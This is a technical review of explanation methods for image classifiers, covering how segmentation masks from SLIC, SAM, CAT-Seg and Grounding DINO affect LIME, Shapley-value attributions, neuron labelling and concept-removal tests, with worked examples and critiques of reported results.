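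The two studies have no segmentation method in common, since Pihlgren and Främling did not test SAM, Quickshift or Felzenszwalb. But both found that changing only the regions can noticeably change how faithful an explanation appears, and that regions that follow the structure of the image tend to do better. Telnoff and colleagues also found that segmentation had the largest effect on the consistency of LIME.

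*AttributionLab* also gives a reason to be cautious about scores like SRG. Zhang and colleagues made their network respond erratically to colours it wasn't designed to handle, to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar images. Pure black is one of these colours, although it looks almost the same as the background. They then ranked eight explanation methods by F1 against the known answer, and again by insertion and deletion with black as the fill. Integrated gradients came seventh on F1 but first on both insertion and deletion.

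The paper reports rank correlations with the known answer of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion, but the rankings in its appendix give −0.36 and −0.19. Switching off the erratic response improved agreement on either set of figures. SRG cancels the general damage that covering does to a classifier, but covering one region may still produce a stranger image than covering another. SLIC's gain of 2 to 3 points over the grid is therefore reasonable evidence of better explanations, but not proof. Pihlgren and Främling themselves question whether such scores can compare different types of heatmap or reflect usefulness to people.

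### Using SAM's masks as regions

LIME needs regions that cover the whole image without overlapping. SAM can outline everything in an image automatically if it is prompted with a grid of points, but the resulting masks don't meet either condition. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, developed DSEG-LIME to clean them up:

1. Discard masks smaller than 500 pixels.
2. Arrange the rest in a tree, with a mask that lies mostly inside another placed below it. A wheel, for example, goes below its car.
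3. Keep only the masks at the top of the tree.
4. Give each leftover pixel to the nearest mask.

LIME then runs as usual. An optional second round replaces the highest-scoring regions with the masks below them in the tree and runs LIME again.

Knab and colleagues tested the method on 100 images, 97 real and three computer-generated, with about 21 regions per image. They tuned the superpixel algorithms to produce similar numbers of regions. Each explanation consisted of up to three regions with unusually high scores. The table shows results for ordinary LIME on the EfficientNetB4 network, plus ratings from 87 people who judged explanations of 20 of the images.

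| Regions | Label changes when the explanation is removed | Label survives when only the explanation is kept | Incremental deletion (lower is better) | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 72 of 100 | 77 of 100 | 1.12 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.81 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 1.49 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.79 | 2.59 |

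The large gain is in the first column. Removing a region that covers an entire object removes all the evidence on that object, so this check shows that the explanation contained the evidence but not that it pinpointed where that evidence was. The gain also depended on the classifier, with DSEG-LIME leading SLIC by 33 images on EfficientNetB4, 16 on ResNet-101, 8 on a vision transformer and 3 on ConvNeXt.

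Incremental deletion is a test that deletes whole regions until the label changes. On this test, SAM regions did worse than SLIC with ordinary LIME but better with three modified versions of LIME, where they scored 0.44 to 0.50. The other segmentations scored about the same with every version, and it is unclear why SAM's scores varied. SAM's advantage is most consistent in the ratings, but these measure how sensible an explanation looks. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not match how the classifier works.

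SAM can also fail to divide an image at all. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, it left the whole image as one region, so LIME had nothing to compare. SLIC divided the same photograph into superpixels, and LIME could produce an explanation from them.

The colour used to fill a hidden region can also spoil the ranking. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes a photograph of a band-aid in which LIME failed to rank the band-aid first with any of eight fill colours. The paper says such failures can occur because the fill resembles the original region or because the region's shape reveals what was there. The 2nd problem is a particular risk with SAM, whose masks follow the shapes of objects. The fill can also be evidence for a label. Black patches look much like benign tumours, and in *LCE* (2024), which presents a SAM-based method for explaining ultrasound classifiers, a classifier labelled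 a completely black image "benign" with 96% probability.

### Shapley values over masks

Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Explain Any Concept*, replaced LIME's linear model with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each SAM mask is a player, and the payoff v(S) is the classifier's probability for the label when only the masks in the set S are visible. Imagine revealing the masks one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change in probability when it appears. A mask's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

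φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here n is the number of masks, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out mask i. The values always add up to the difference between the probability with all masks visible and the probability with none.

Computing Shapley values directly on the classifier took more than 24 hours for one image. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a small substitute network for each image. The substitute takes the list of visible masks, predicts the features the classifier would compute, and passes them through the classifier's final layer. This cut the time to about four minutes, but the resulting Shapley values describe the substitute, which may differ from the classifier.

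On ImageNet, Explain Any Concept scored 83.4 on insertion, compared with 76.6 for LIME with superpixels, and 23.8 on deletion, compared with 25.3. The masks may not account for all of this improvement. When Sun and colleagues kept the SAM masks but used a linear substitute, as LIME does, insertion fell by 3.7 points on ImageNet and by 12.2 points on COCO, another set of photographs. Knab and colleagues compared the two SAM-based methods on 50 images. Removing the explanation changed the label for 38 with Explain Any Concept and for 27 with DSEG-LIME. Since SAM supplied the masks for both, most of that difference probably comes from how the methods process and score them.

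### Overlaps, gaps and missing levels

Explain Any Concept treats SAM's masks as a flat list of independent players. Rashid and colleagues object to using the masks this way without first reorganising them. SAM's automatic mode removes near-duplicates by comparing the boxes around masks, which leaves many pixels in more than one mask and others in none. It also doesn't record which masks are parts of others.

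A small example shows the effect of an overlap. Suppose a classifier gives "red-winged blackbird" a probability of 0.1 for a blank image. Seeing the red patch adds 0.5, seeing the reeds adds 0.3, and nothing else matters. SAM returns three masks:

- the bird, with 1,000 pixels
- the wing, with 300 pixels, all of them inside the bird mask
- the reeds, with 2,000 pixels

The red patch is on the wing, so it belongs to two masks. We assume that a pixel is visible whenever at least one of its masks is.

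| Mask | Gain when shown alone | Shapley value | Shapley value without the wing mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Wing | 0.5 | 0.25 | – |
| Reeds | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The masks add a total of 1.3 to the probability when shown one at a time but only 0.8 when shown together, because the first total counts the patch twice. Shapley values have the correct total because they credit the patch only to whichever of the two masks appears first. Each mask comes first half the time, so each gets half of the patch's 0.5, and the reeds rank first. A reader would conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the background. Hiding a pixel whenever any of its masks is hidden gives the same Shapley values.

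Gaps cause a different error. If SAM returned no mask for the reeds and they stayed visible throughout, their 0.3 would be part of the starting probability and no mask would get credit for it. SAM 3 tends to miss whole objects when given a name, which could produce large gaps. Sun and colleagues accept that poorly identified concepts weaken their explanations.

The available repairs also have drawbacks. DSEG-LIME removes overlaps by keeping only the top masks and fills gaps by assigning pixels to the nearest mask, so some of the reeds could end up in the bird's region. *LCE* drops the smaller of two masks when they overlap by more than 90%. If that means 90% of the smaller mask's area, the rule would remove every mask of a part that lies inside a mask of the whole object.

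ShapBPT builds its regions without SAM, starting with single pixels and repeatedly merging the two neighbouring regions whose union has the lowest combined score for colour variation, area and perimeter. The merges form a tree in which every region has two parts, with no overlaps or gaps. The method then works down from the whole image, splitting the region with the largest total score into its two parts. It evaluates each part once with the other visible and once with the other hidden, and averages the results. Later splits can correct a poor first division, whereas LIME and Explain Any Concept keep their initial regions.

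In tests on several classifiers, ShapBPT generally outperformed both LIME with Quickshift regions and the rectangle-based method. Rashid and colleagues left a comparison with a hierarchy of SAM masks for future work, so their results don't show that colour-based regions are better than non-overlapping SAM regions.

### Small evidence inside a large region

Even clean object masks can't show which part of an object mattered. Suppose two classifiers both give "red-winged blackbird" 0.9 when the bird is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden, but one uses the whole bird and the other uses only the red patch. If the bird is a single region and nothing else matters, LIME and Shapley values score it 0.8 for both classifiers. Extra perturbed copies of the image can't distinguish the classifiers, and neither can any other check that shows or hides the bird as a whole.

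In *AttributionLab*, whole-patch regions could reach an F1 of 0.67 because half of each patch was relevant. If only 5% had been relevant, the same perfect outlines would have had a precision of 0.05 and an F1 of at most about 0.10.

Knab and colleagues show a real case, a photograph of a horse-zebra cross that EfficientNetB4 labelled "zebra". With only the top masks, DSEG-LIME highlighted the entire animal. The second round, which used the smaller masks inside it, highlighted areas with zebra-like stripes. Over the 100 images, however, removing the explanation changed the label in only 45 cases after the second round, down from 72 and close to SLIC's 39. The second round also depends on SAM having found suitable parts. For a photograph of a banana, there were no smaller masks, so the explanation stayed the same.

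ShapBPT can in principle keep splitting regions down to single pixels, but both methods first search inside regions that already have high scores. If the red patch adds 0.4 to the probability and an unusual beak subtracts 0.4, the bird's total is close to zero. Either method may then use its computation on other regions and never separate the patch from the beak.

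## Neuron labels computed from machine-drawn masks

LIME and Shapley values score the regions of a single photograph. Other methods name each neuron in a classifier, using names such as "sports field" or "white cat". They use masks to record where each concept appears across thousands of photographs, then name each neuron after the concept that best matches the places where the neuron is active. A wrong name can therefore become the explanation, unlike in LIME.

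The labeled neurons belong to convolutional networks. Each neuron responds to one pattern at any position in the image and produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that gives the strength of its response at each position.

### How Network Dissection names a neuron

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the basic procedure:

1. Run the classifier on a large set of images that have concept masks, called the probing dataset, and record the neuron's activation maps.
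2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the masks and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute a single IoU between the marked pixels and the concept's masks, pooling the pixels of all images.
5. Name the neuron after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

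The masks came from Broden, which merges several datasets and covers about 1,200 scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Software assigned the colour labels and people labelled the rest, with some mistakes.

Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers whether the labels described the image patches that activated each neuron most. The workers accepted 71% of the labels for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, compared with 91% of labels written by people. They accepted only 37% for the first layer, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early neurons detect. A neuron that responds to something Broden has no label for gets a poor label or none.

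*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low. Two areas of equal size reach it if they share 8% of their pixels. Scores are low partly because the areas being compared differ in size. The marked pixels make up about 0.5% of the dataset, so a concept that covers 5% of it can't score above 0.1, even if the neuron is active only within that concept. The paper also points out that a matching label doesn't show that the neuron plays that role in the classifier's predictions.

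### From single concepts to formulas

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) labels neurons with logical formulas instead of single concepts. AND keeps the pixels that are in both masks, OR keeps those in either mask, and NOT excludes a mask. For example, "(cat AND white) OR dog" covers the white areas of cats and the whole of every dog. Each neuron's label is the formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the neuron's active pixels.

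With 150 concepts and the operators AND, OR and AND NOT, there are about 30 million formulas of up to three concepts, which is too many to try. Mu and Andreas used beam search, keeping the ten best formulas at each step and extending each one with every other concept.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises types of places. Average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields raised this to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. Another neuron was labelled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Some of the increase in IoU is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose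 a shorter one.

Mask errors can also affect formulas in more ways. A three-part formula depends on three sets of masks, and NOT reverses the effect of a miss, so the missed pixels are added instead of left out. If a segmenter fails to mark a patch of blue water as blue, the patch is wrongly included in "water AND NOT blue".

Both methods look only at a neuron's strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and finds a formula for each. In the lowest range, 93% of the sampled ResNet-18 neurons got a "default" label such as "black OR blue OR grey". The share was 37% in the second range, 1% in the third and zero in the top two. Untrained networks got the same sort of label, so it isn't evidence of what a neuron has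 learned.

### Replacing human masks with CAT-Seg's

All these methods need a mask for every concept in every probing image, and producing these masks by hand is expensive. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used masks from CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary segmenter, and compared the results with those from human masks.

The experiment produced explanations for all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted by type of place. The probing images were the validation photographs of ADE20K, which have human masks for 150 concepts. One version used these human masks, and another used masks drawn by CAT-Seg, which received the concept names but not the human masks. Both versions used the same search, five activation ranges and formulas of up to three concepts. A third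 version used Mask2Former, a segmenter limited to the fixed list of concepts in COCO.

| Activation range | IoU, human masks | IoU, Mask2Former | IoU, CAT-Seg | Labels shared by human masks and CAT-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

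The paper's main results list 0.130 for CAT-Seg in the third range, but that whole row is a copy of the one for the second range. The value of 0.105, from the appendix, is almost certainly correct.

CAT-Seg's masks are as good as human ones when judged by IoU alone, and La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that explanation quality does not drop significantly. But 44% of the labels differ in the top range, where a neuron's response is strongest and its label most informative. The high agreement in the lowest range means little, because most neurons there probably have default labels.

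Even 56% may overstate the agreement. The percentages appear to be based on individual concepts, and the paper's method for comparing formulas ignores concepts that follow NOT. Because a formula can contain up to three concepts, the share of neurons whose whole explanation stayed the same could be much lower.

Each version scores its labels against its own masks, so the IoU scores can't show which labels are better. If CAT-Seg labels every storage tank an arcade machine, a neuron that responds to tanks will match "arcade machine" very well. Scoring each version's labels against the other version's masks would be more informative, but La Rosa and Gilpin don't report either result.

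They repeated the comparison with four other open-vocabulary segmenters, whose average IoU in the top range was between 0.064 and 0.082. They concluded that the quality of the explanations doesn't depend strictly on the segmenter. But they measured shared labels only for CAT-Seg, so the five segmenters could produce different labels for many neurons despite similar scores.

The result is less favourable on Pascal VOC, one of the additional datasets, which has human masks for only 20 kinds of object and leaves most of each photograph unlabelled. On a sample of 50 neurons, average IoU in the top range was 0.077 with human masks and 0.051 with CAT-Seg, and the other four open-vocabulary segmenters also scored below 0.06. A likely reason is that CAT-Seg must give every pixel a name from the list. When the list has no word for a wall or a lawn, CAT-Seg assigns those pixels to the object that matches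 best. The share of a label's pixels where the neuron was active fell from 10.6% to 5.8%, which fits with masks that spread too far.

### What the user study can show

La Rosa and Gilpin also recruited 100 people to judge labels for the top activation range, and excluded three who finished too quickly. Participants saw photographs with only the neuron's active areas visible. They rated how many of the label's concepts appeared in those areas, how many had the right level of detail, and how many seemed useful for the classifier's task, each on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

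| Masks | Appears in the active areas | Right level of detail | Useful for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Mask2Former | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| CAT-Seg | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |

The differences between human masks and CAT-Seg were not statistically significant. These ratings have an advantage over IoU because they compare a label with the photographs without relying on a mask. However, each method's labels came from different neurons, so nobody compared two labels for the same neuron. The study used 60 neurons per classifier, divided among three methods and three questions. If the division was even, each average in the table is based on six or seven neurons.

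La Rosa and Gilpin considered asking people to rank labels for the same neuron. They decided against it mainly because this would have put human-drawn masks at a disadvantage in a second test, on a bird classifier, where those masks came from unrelated photographs. The Places365 test doesn't have that problem, so a direct comparison would have been possible there.

### How a label changes while the score holds

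The reported IoU is the highest among many candidate concepts. If a mask error lowers the correct concept's score enough, the runner-up replaces it, often with a score nearly as high.

Suppose a neuron's active area has 100 pixels. Concept A's mask has 120 pixels, 60 of them in the active area, so its intersection over union (IoU) is 60 / (100 + 120 − 60), or 0.375. Concept B's mask has 100 pixels, 50 of them in the active area, so its IoU is 50/150, or 0.333. The two masks partly overlap, as those of a bird and its wing do. The neuron gets the label A because A has the higher IoU.

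| Segmenter's masks | IoU of A | IoU of B | Label | Reported IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.375 | 0.333 | A | 0.375 |
| 20 of A's overlapping pixels missing | 0.25 | 0.333 | B | 0.333 |
| Those 20 pixels assigned to B instead | 0.25 | 0.467 | B | 0.467 |

When the segmenter drops 20 of A's overlapping pixels, A's IoU falls by a third and the label changes, but the reported score drops only from 0.375 to 0.333. If the segmenter assigns those pixels to B instead of dropping them, and B's mask didn't already include them, the label is wrong and the reported score rises above 0.375. CAT-Seg is more likely to make this second error, because a pixel that loses one name has to get another. The average IoU can therefore hold steady or rise even when many labels are wrong.

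For real neurons, the best formula often scores only slightly higher than another one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), also by La Rosa and Gilpin, presents an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. On Broden, where concept masks often overlap, beam search using the same masks returned a different formula from this algorithm for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Among the neurons whose formulas differed, the average gain in IoU was only 0.002 to 0.004. For one neuron, "(table OR sink) AND white" scored 0.036 and "(white AND table) OR sink" scored 0.040. When scores are this close, a small mask error could easily change the label.

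Thin margins probably also help explain why the two sets of masks disagree most in the top range, where average IoU is lowest. Strong activations also tend to match specific objects, which appear in fewer photographs than sky or buildings. If CAT-Seg tends to misname whole objects, as SAM 3 does, a few mistakes could remove much of a rare concept's total area.

### What kinds of labels changed

La Rosa and Gilpin examined the top-range differences using WordNet, a database that links words to more general terms. If the two versions gave a neuron different concepts that shared a meaningful general term, they replaced both concepts with that term and ran CAT-Seg again. Three rounds reduced the 150 concepts to 101. They sorted the remaining differences by how often the two concepts appeared together in the images that matched the explanation.

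| Relation between the two concepts | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| WordNet has a suitable general term for both | 4% |
| They appear together in more than 75% of the images | 8% |
| They appear together in 50% to 75% | 17% |
| They appear together less often or never | 19% |

The categories add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% of labels that differ, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

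La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the first two rows, 12% in total, to differences in granularity, meaning how finely the masks or names divide the scene. Some are harmless. For instance, WordNet couldn't unify "cushion" and "pillow", and SAM 3 confused the two. But their examples also include concepts that nearly always appear together, such as "traffic light" and "road" or "mountain" and "hill". A neuron that detects traffic lights is different from one that detects roads, even if most photographs of one include the other.

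La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the last two rows, 36% in total, to missing vocabulary. If the list has no word for what a neuron detects, each version assigns a substitute, and slightly different masks lead to different substitutes. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, which were not on the list, so both versions labelled it with related concepts such as "trade name". This explanation is plausible, but how often two concepts appear together can't confirm it. Two concepts that rarely appear together might both be substitutes for a missing word, or one might be correct and the other a segmentation error. They also found outright errors, including tanks that CAT-Seg labelled as arcade machines, but considered them easy to spot by looking at the images.

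When the vocabulary lacks concepts, they add words and run the segmenter again. After they added the missing shop concepts, the neuron's explanation included them and its IoU rose. They argue that adding words is safe because the search discards any new concept that doesn't improve the match. However, the search only checks the match against CAT-Seg's masks, and having more candidates makes a higher score more likely by chance. Adding a word can also change the masks of existing concepts, because all the words on a list compete for the same pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin warn of this effect but saw little change in their own explanations, apart from the concepts that follow NOT.

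### Human masks are not a perfect standard

By itself, the 44% difference shows that neuron labels are sensitive to the source of the masks. It does not show which source is more accurate, so it is not an error rate for CAT-Seg. La Rosa and Gilpin reply to such concerns that human annotation is also inconsistent, and that biases are as hard to detect in human masks as in machine masks. Annotators might use "mountain" in one photograph and "hill" in a similar one, and a neuron's label could depend on that choice. A useful baseline would be to have two groups of people annotate the same images separately and compare the resulting neuron labels. If those also differed by 44%, CAT-Seg would be no worse than another group of annotators.

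A test without masks could help decide between competing labels. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to produce pictures of whatever a label describes, then checks whether they activate the neuron more than a control set of ordinary photographs does. The score is the probability that a random generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than a random control photograph. For the output neurons of a ResNet-18, whose correct labels are known, the true label scored 0.98 on average and a random label 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

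If a neuron is labelled "CD player" using human masks but "video player" using CAT-Seg's masks, one could generate pictures of both and see which activate it more. This works less well for concepts that usually appear together, since most generated pictures of a traffic light would probably include a road. The method also averages activation over the whole picture, so it can't show which object caused the response.

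### A bird classifier without suitable human masks

Machine masks are most useful when the alternative is human masks from unrelated photographs. La Rosa and Gilpin tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs labelled by species. CUB had no human masks for the concepts they needed, so they compared three ways to label the network's 2,048 neurons: ADE20K's photographs with their human masks, bird photographs with masks from Mask2Former, and bird photographs with masks from CAT-Seg. They gave CAT-Seg the ADE20K concepts and lists of species, colours, shapes and body parts. The table shows results for the top activation range.

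| Masks and photographs | IoU | Share of active pixels inside the label's mask | Share of the label's mask that is active | Rated usefulness for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human masks, ADE20K | 0.052 | 14.4% | 10.0% | 1.51 |
| Mask2Former, birds | 0.029 | 67.4% | 3.3% | 2.59 |
| CAT-Seg, birds | 0.077 | 18.8% | 13.1% | 4.30 |

With ADE20K's human masks, some neurons got labels such as "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (0.22). The first score is more than four times CAT-Seg's average. But the classifier is meant to recognise birds, and a neuron's response to furniture that the classifier never saw in training doesn't show what the neuron detects in a bird photograph. The "pool table" label is therefore misleading despite its high score, even though the masks may well have been accurate and the neuron may really respond to pool tables.

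Mask2Former's labels, by contrast, were too broad. Its fixed list of classes includes "bird" but no species or colours, so neurons that respond to a wing or a head got the label "bird". The label's mask contained most of the active pixels, but the neuron was active in only 3.3% of the masked area. Participants still gave these labels the highest rating for appearing in the active areas, 3.83 compared with 3.32 for CAT-Seg.

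CAT-Seg's labels are clearly more informative than the other two sets, but its usefulness rating of 4.30 is partly due to the word lists. Most of the available words are bird species, colours and body parts, so almost any label will sound useful for recognising birds, even if the mask is wrong. La Rosa and Gilpin also refined the lists while working with CAT-Seg. The other open-vocabulary segmenters averaged an IoU of 0.042 to 0.068 with the same lists.

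The accuracy of CAT-Seg's masks for concepts such as "curved bird's bill" is unknown. La Rosa and Gilpin note that segmenters like CAT-Seg handle patterns worse than objects, partly because their developers trained them with phrases like "a photo of a", which suit objects better. The species masks would be easier to check, because CUB records the species in every photograph. Counting how often CAT-Seg marks a black-footed albatross in photographs of other birds would show how much to trust a neuron label that names the species.

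## Removing detected objects to measure what a classifier uses

A neuron's label describes what activates the neuron, but the classifier may make little use of that neuron. A removal test measures how much a concept affects the prediction. Researchers find the concept in a photograph, hide it, run the classifier again and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If covering a bird's red patch lowers the probability of "red-winged blackbird" from 0.90 to 0.35, the patch has a measured effect of 0.55.

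The test attributes the whole drop in the classifier's score to the named concept, even if the detector selected a red leaf instead of the patch or the pixels used to fill the removed region changed the prediction.

### How Hide and Seek works

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automated the removal test for any concept that a user can name and that occupies a definite place in the image. Their method needs no access to the classifier's weights and no labelled examples of the concept. It relies on SigLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors, with similar vectors for an image and a text that match. The steps are:

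1. Turn the concept's name into a vector v. Subtract the average vector of a large set of words, then adjust the vectors so that no two concepts on the list overlap.
2. From a collection of images, take the 50 whose vectors are most similar to v.
3. Divide each image into square patches and compute the similarity of each patch to v. Mask the patches whose similarity exceeds μ + 1.5σ, where μ is the mean similarity and σ the standard deviation.
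4. Fill the masked patches in seven ways, including black, white, blur, noise and a change of hue. Keep the version whose change in the image's vector points most nearly along v.
5. Run the classifier on the original image x and the masked image x̃.

If M(x) is the probability of the class, the scores are

local attribution = M(x) − M(x̃)

global attribution = mean of the local attributions / their standard deviation

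Dividing by the standard deviation lowers the score of concepts with erratic results, which may mean that SigLIP's vector is poor or that the collection lacks the concept. It also lowers the score of concepts whose effect really varies between images. For example, a concept that lowers the probability by 0.6 in half of the images and has no effect in the rest has a mean of 0.3 and a global score of 1. A concept that lowers it by about 0.05 in every image, with a standard deviation of 0.01, scores 5.

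The threshold in step 3 is relative, so it picks out the best-matching patches, usually about 7% of them, even if the concept is absent. It also limits the size of the mask, because at most 31% of any set of numbers can lie more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If μ and σ come from a single image, as the main text describes, the mask can't fully cover a concept that fills half the image. But the appendix computes them across all of a concept's images, which would remove this limit for individual images.

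A fall in probability also depends on the classifier's initial confidence. Classifiers compute a raw score for each label, called a logit, and convert the logits to probabilities. With two labels, reducing one label's logit lead from 6 to 4 lowers its probability by only 0.02, while reducing it from 1 to −1 lowers it by 0.46. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured the fall in the logit instead. They kept only images where the fall passed a threshold, which suited their aim of tracing a cue's influence through the network's layers. An average over those images would overstate the cue's usual effect.

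### How the "ground truth" was made

Tokas and colleagues compared Hide and Seek with two established methods. TCAV finds a direction in the classifier's activations that represents a concept and measures how sensitive the class score is to changes in that direction. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) learns to reproduce the classifier's predictions from concept scores, and its weights are used to measure each concept's importance.

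The researchers judged all three methods against another removal test, which they call ground truth. For each concept, they took 100 images that contained it, filled its mask with black and averaged the fall in probability. They then computed the rank correlation between these averages and each method's global scores.

For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the classifiers predicted "attractive" and "male". The 26 concepts included blond hair and smiling, and the masks came from existing annotations. Even accurate masks can't separate concepts that share a region; for example, hiding the mouth to remove a smile also removes any lipstick.

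COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes, had no masks for the Broden concepts that the researchers wanted to test with 20 classes. To create them, the researchers gave Grounding DINO all the concept names at once, removed duplicate boxes and passed the rest to SAM. If a concept appeared several times in an image, they merged its masks and hid all the instances at once. The COCO-Stuff ground truth therefore includes any errors made by Grounding DINO and SAM.

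Grounding DINO has two cut-offs, one for its confidence in a box and one for how well the box matches the text. Tokas and colleagues tried 16 pairs of values on 1,000 COCO images and compared the results with COCO's hand-drawn boxes. The best pair, 0.30 for both, gave a mean IoU of 0.67. Since 0.30 was the lowest box cut-off they tried, a lower one might have given a higher IoU.

The paper's cut-offs were tuned only on concepts that share a name with one of COCO's 80 classes. Those classes are whole objects such as dogs and bicycles, while Broden also covers parts, materials and colours. The paper's COCO-Stuff examples include the concepts "black" and "blurry", and it is hard to say what a correct box for "blurry" would look like. The accuracy of the boxes for such concepts is unknown.

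A mean IoU of 0.67 could mean that all the boxes are slightly loose, or that three quarters of them have an IoU of about 0.9 and the rest miss completely. Complete misses would do far more damage to a removal test than loose boxes. The researchers computed precision and recall, which would help distinguish these cases, but the paper reports neither.

Recall matters because one missed object can preserve the prediction. If a photograph shows three red-winged blackbirds and the detector finds two, the third may keep the label's probability high after the other two are removed. If recall is 0.9 and misses are independent, the detector finds all three birds in only 73% of photographs with three birds.

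### The mislabelled Broden concepts

The concept examples for COCO-Stuff came from a repackaged version of Broden with cropped images for 170 concepts. After inconsistent early results, Tokas and colleagues tested whether SigLIP's vector for each concept could separate the images labelled with that concept from the others. They found that the labels were wrong in the worst cases, although they had expected to find concepts that SigLIP represented poorly.

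They dropped 27 of the 170 concepts (16%), including "beak", "mouth", "clock", "mouse" and "bathroom". The errors may come from the repackaging, so they don't necessarily affect the original Broden, which Network Dissection used to label neurons.

Wrong examples hurt TCAV and any version of PCBM that learns from them, but not Hide and Seek or the removal standard, which use only the concept names. Dropping the 27 concepts therefore made the comparison fairer. But the researchers inspected only the concepts that did worst with SigLIP, so less obvious errors could remain and still hurt the competing methods.

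Removing 27 concepts leaves 143, the number the appendix gives for the COCO-Stuff standard. The main text gives 103, which matches its total of 2,060 pairs of classes and concepts (103 × 20). The paper doesn't explain why the other 40 are missing. Grounding DINO may have found them in too few images, in which case the detector also affected which concepts were compared.

### Why the correlation was lower on COCO-Stuff

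The table shows the rank correlations with the standard for three classifiers. The PCBM row gives the best of three versions in each column.

| Method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, ViT | CelebA, ConvNeXt | COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | COCO-Stuff, ViT | COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| PCBM | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.291 | 0.168 | 0.211 | 0.214 |
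| Hide and Seek | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.257 |

Hide and Seek agreed best with the standard in every column, but its correlation for ResNet-18 was only about half as high on COCO-Stuff as on CelebA. Errors in the COCO-Stuff masks could produce a drop like this even if Hide and Seek worked equally well on both datasets. Random errors move concepts up and down the standard's ranking, and no method can predict those moves. If the errors are independent of the method being tested, then approximately

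observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in the standard that reflects real differences between concepts. Suppose the CelebA standard is perfect and the true correlation is 0.615 on both datasets. Noise would then explain the whole drop if the COCO-Stuff standard had a reliability of 0.26.

Tokas and colleagues don't estimate the reliability, so the share of the drop due to noise is unknown. Street scenes and kitchens are more cluttered than portraits, and SigLIP may locate concepts in them less accurately. Many of the 2,060 pairs probably have effects close to zero, which makes their order nearly random even with perfect masks. The drop also varied from about a third for ViT to a half for ResNet-18, although the masks were presumably the same.

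Mask errors can also raise the correlation. If Grounding DINO and SigLIP both label a remote control as a computer mouse, the method and the standard hide the same wrong object and give similar estimates of its effect.

To estimate the noise, one could compute the standard twice for concepts that share a name with a COCO class, once with COCO's hand-drawn masks and once with the masks from Grounding DINO and SAM, then correlate the results. This would probably underestimate the noise, because the researchers tuned Grounding DINO on these same concepts.

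### When the method and the standard are built alike

Hide and Seek has a built-in advantage in this comparison, since it and the standard both hide a region and measure the fall in probability. TCAV and PCBM measure something else, so they could disagree with the standard without being wrong about the classifier.

Tokas and colleagues respond to this objection with an experiment that doesn't use the standard. They trained 11 classifiers, adding a coloured block to 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the training images. The block was always in the same position and had a different colour for each class. As the block becomes more common, a classifier can rely more on it and less on the real concepts, so the average attribution to those concepts should fall.

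The average attribution from Hide and Seek correlated strongly with the classifiers' performance without the block, at 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. The two versions of PCBM built on vision-language models had positive correlations on CelebA and negative ones on COCO-Stuff.

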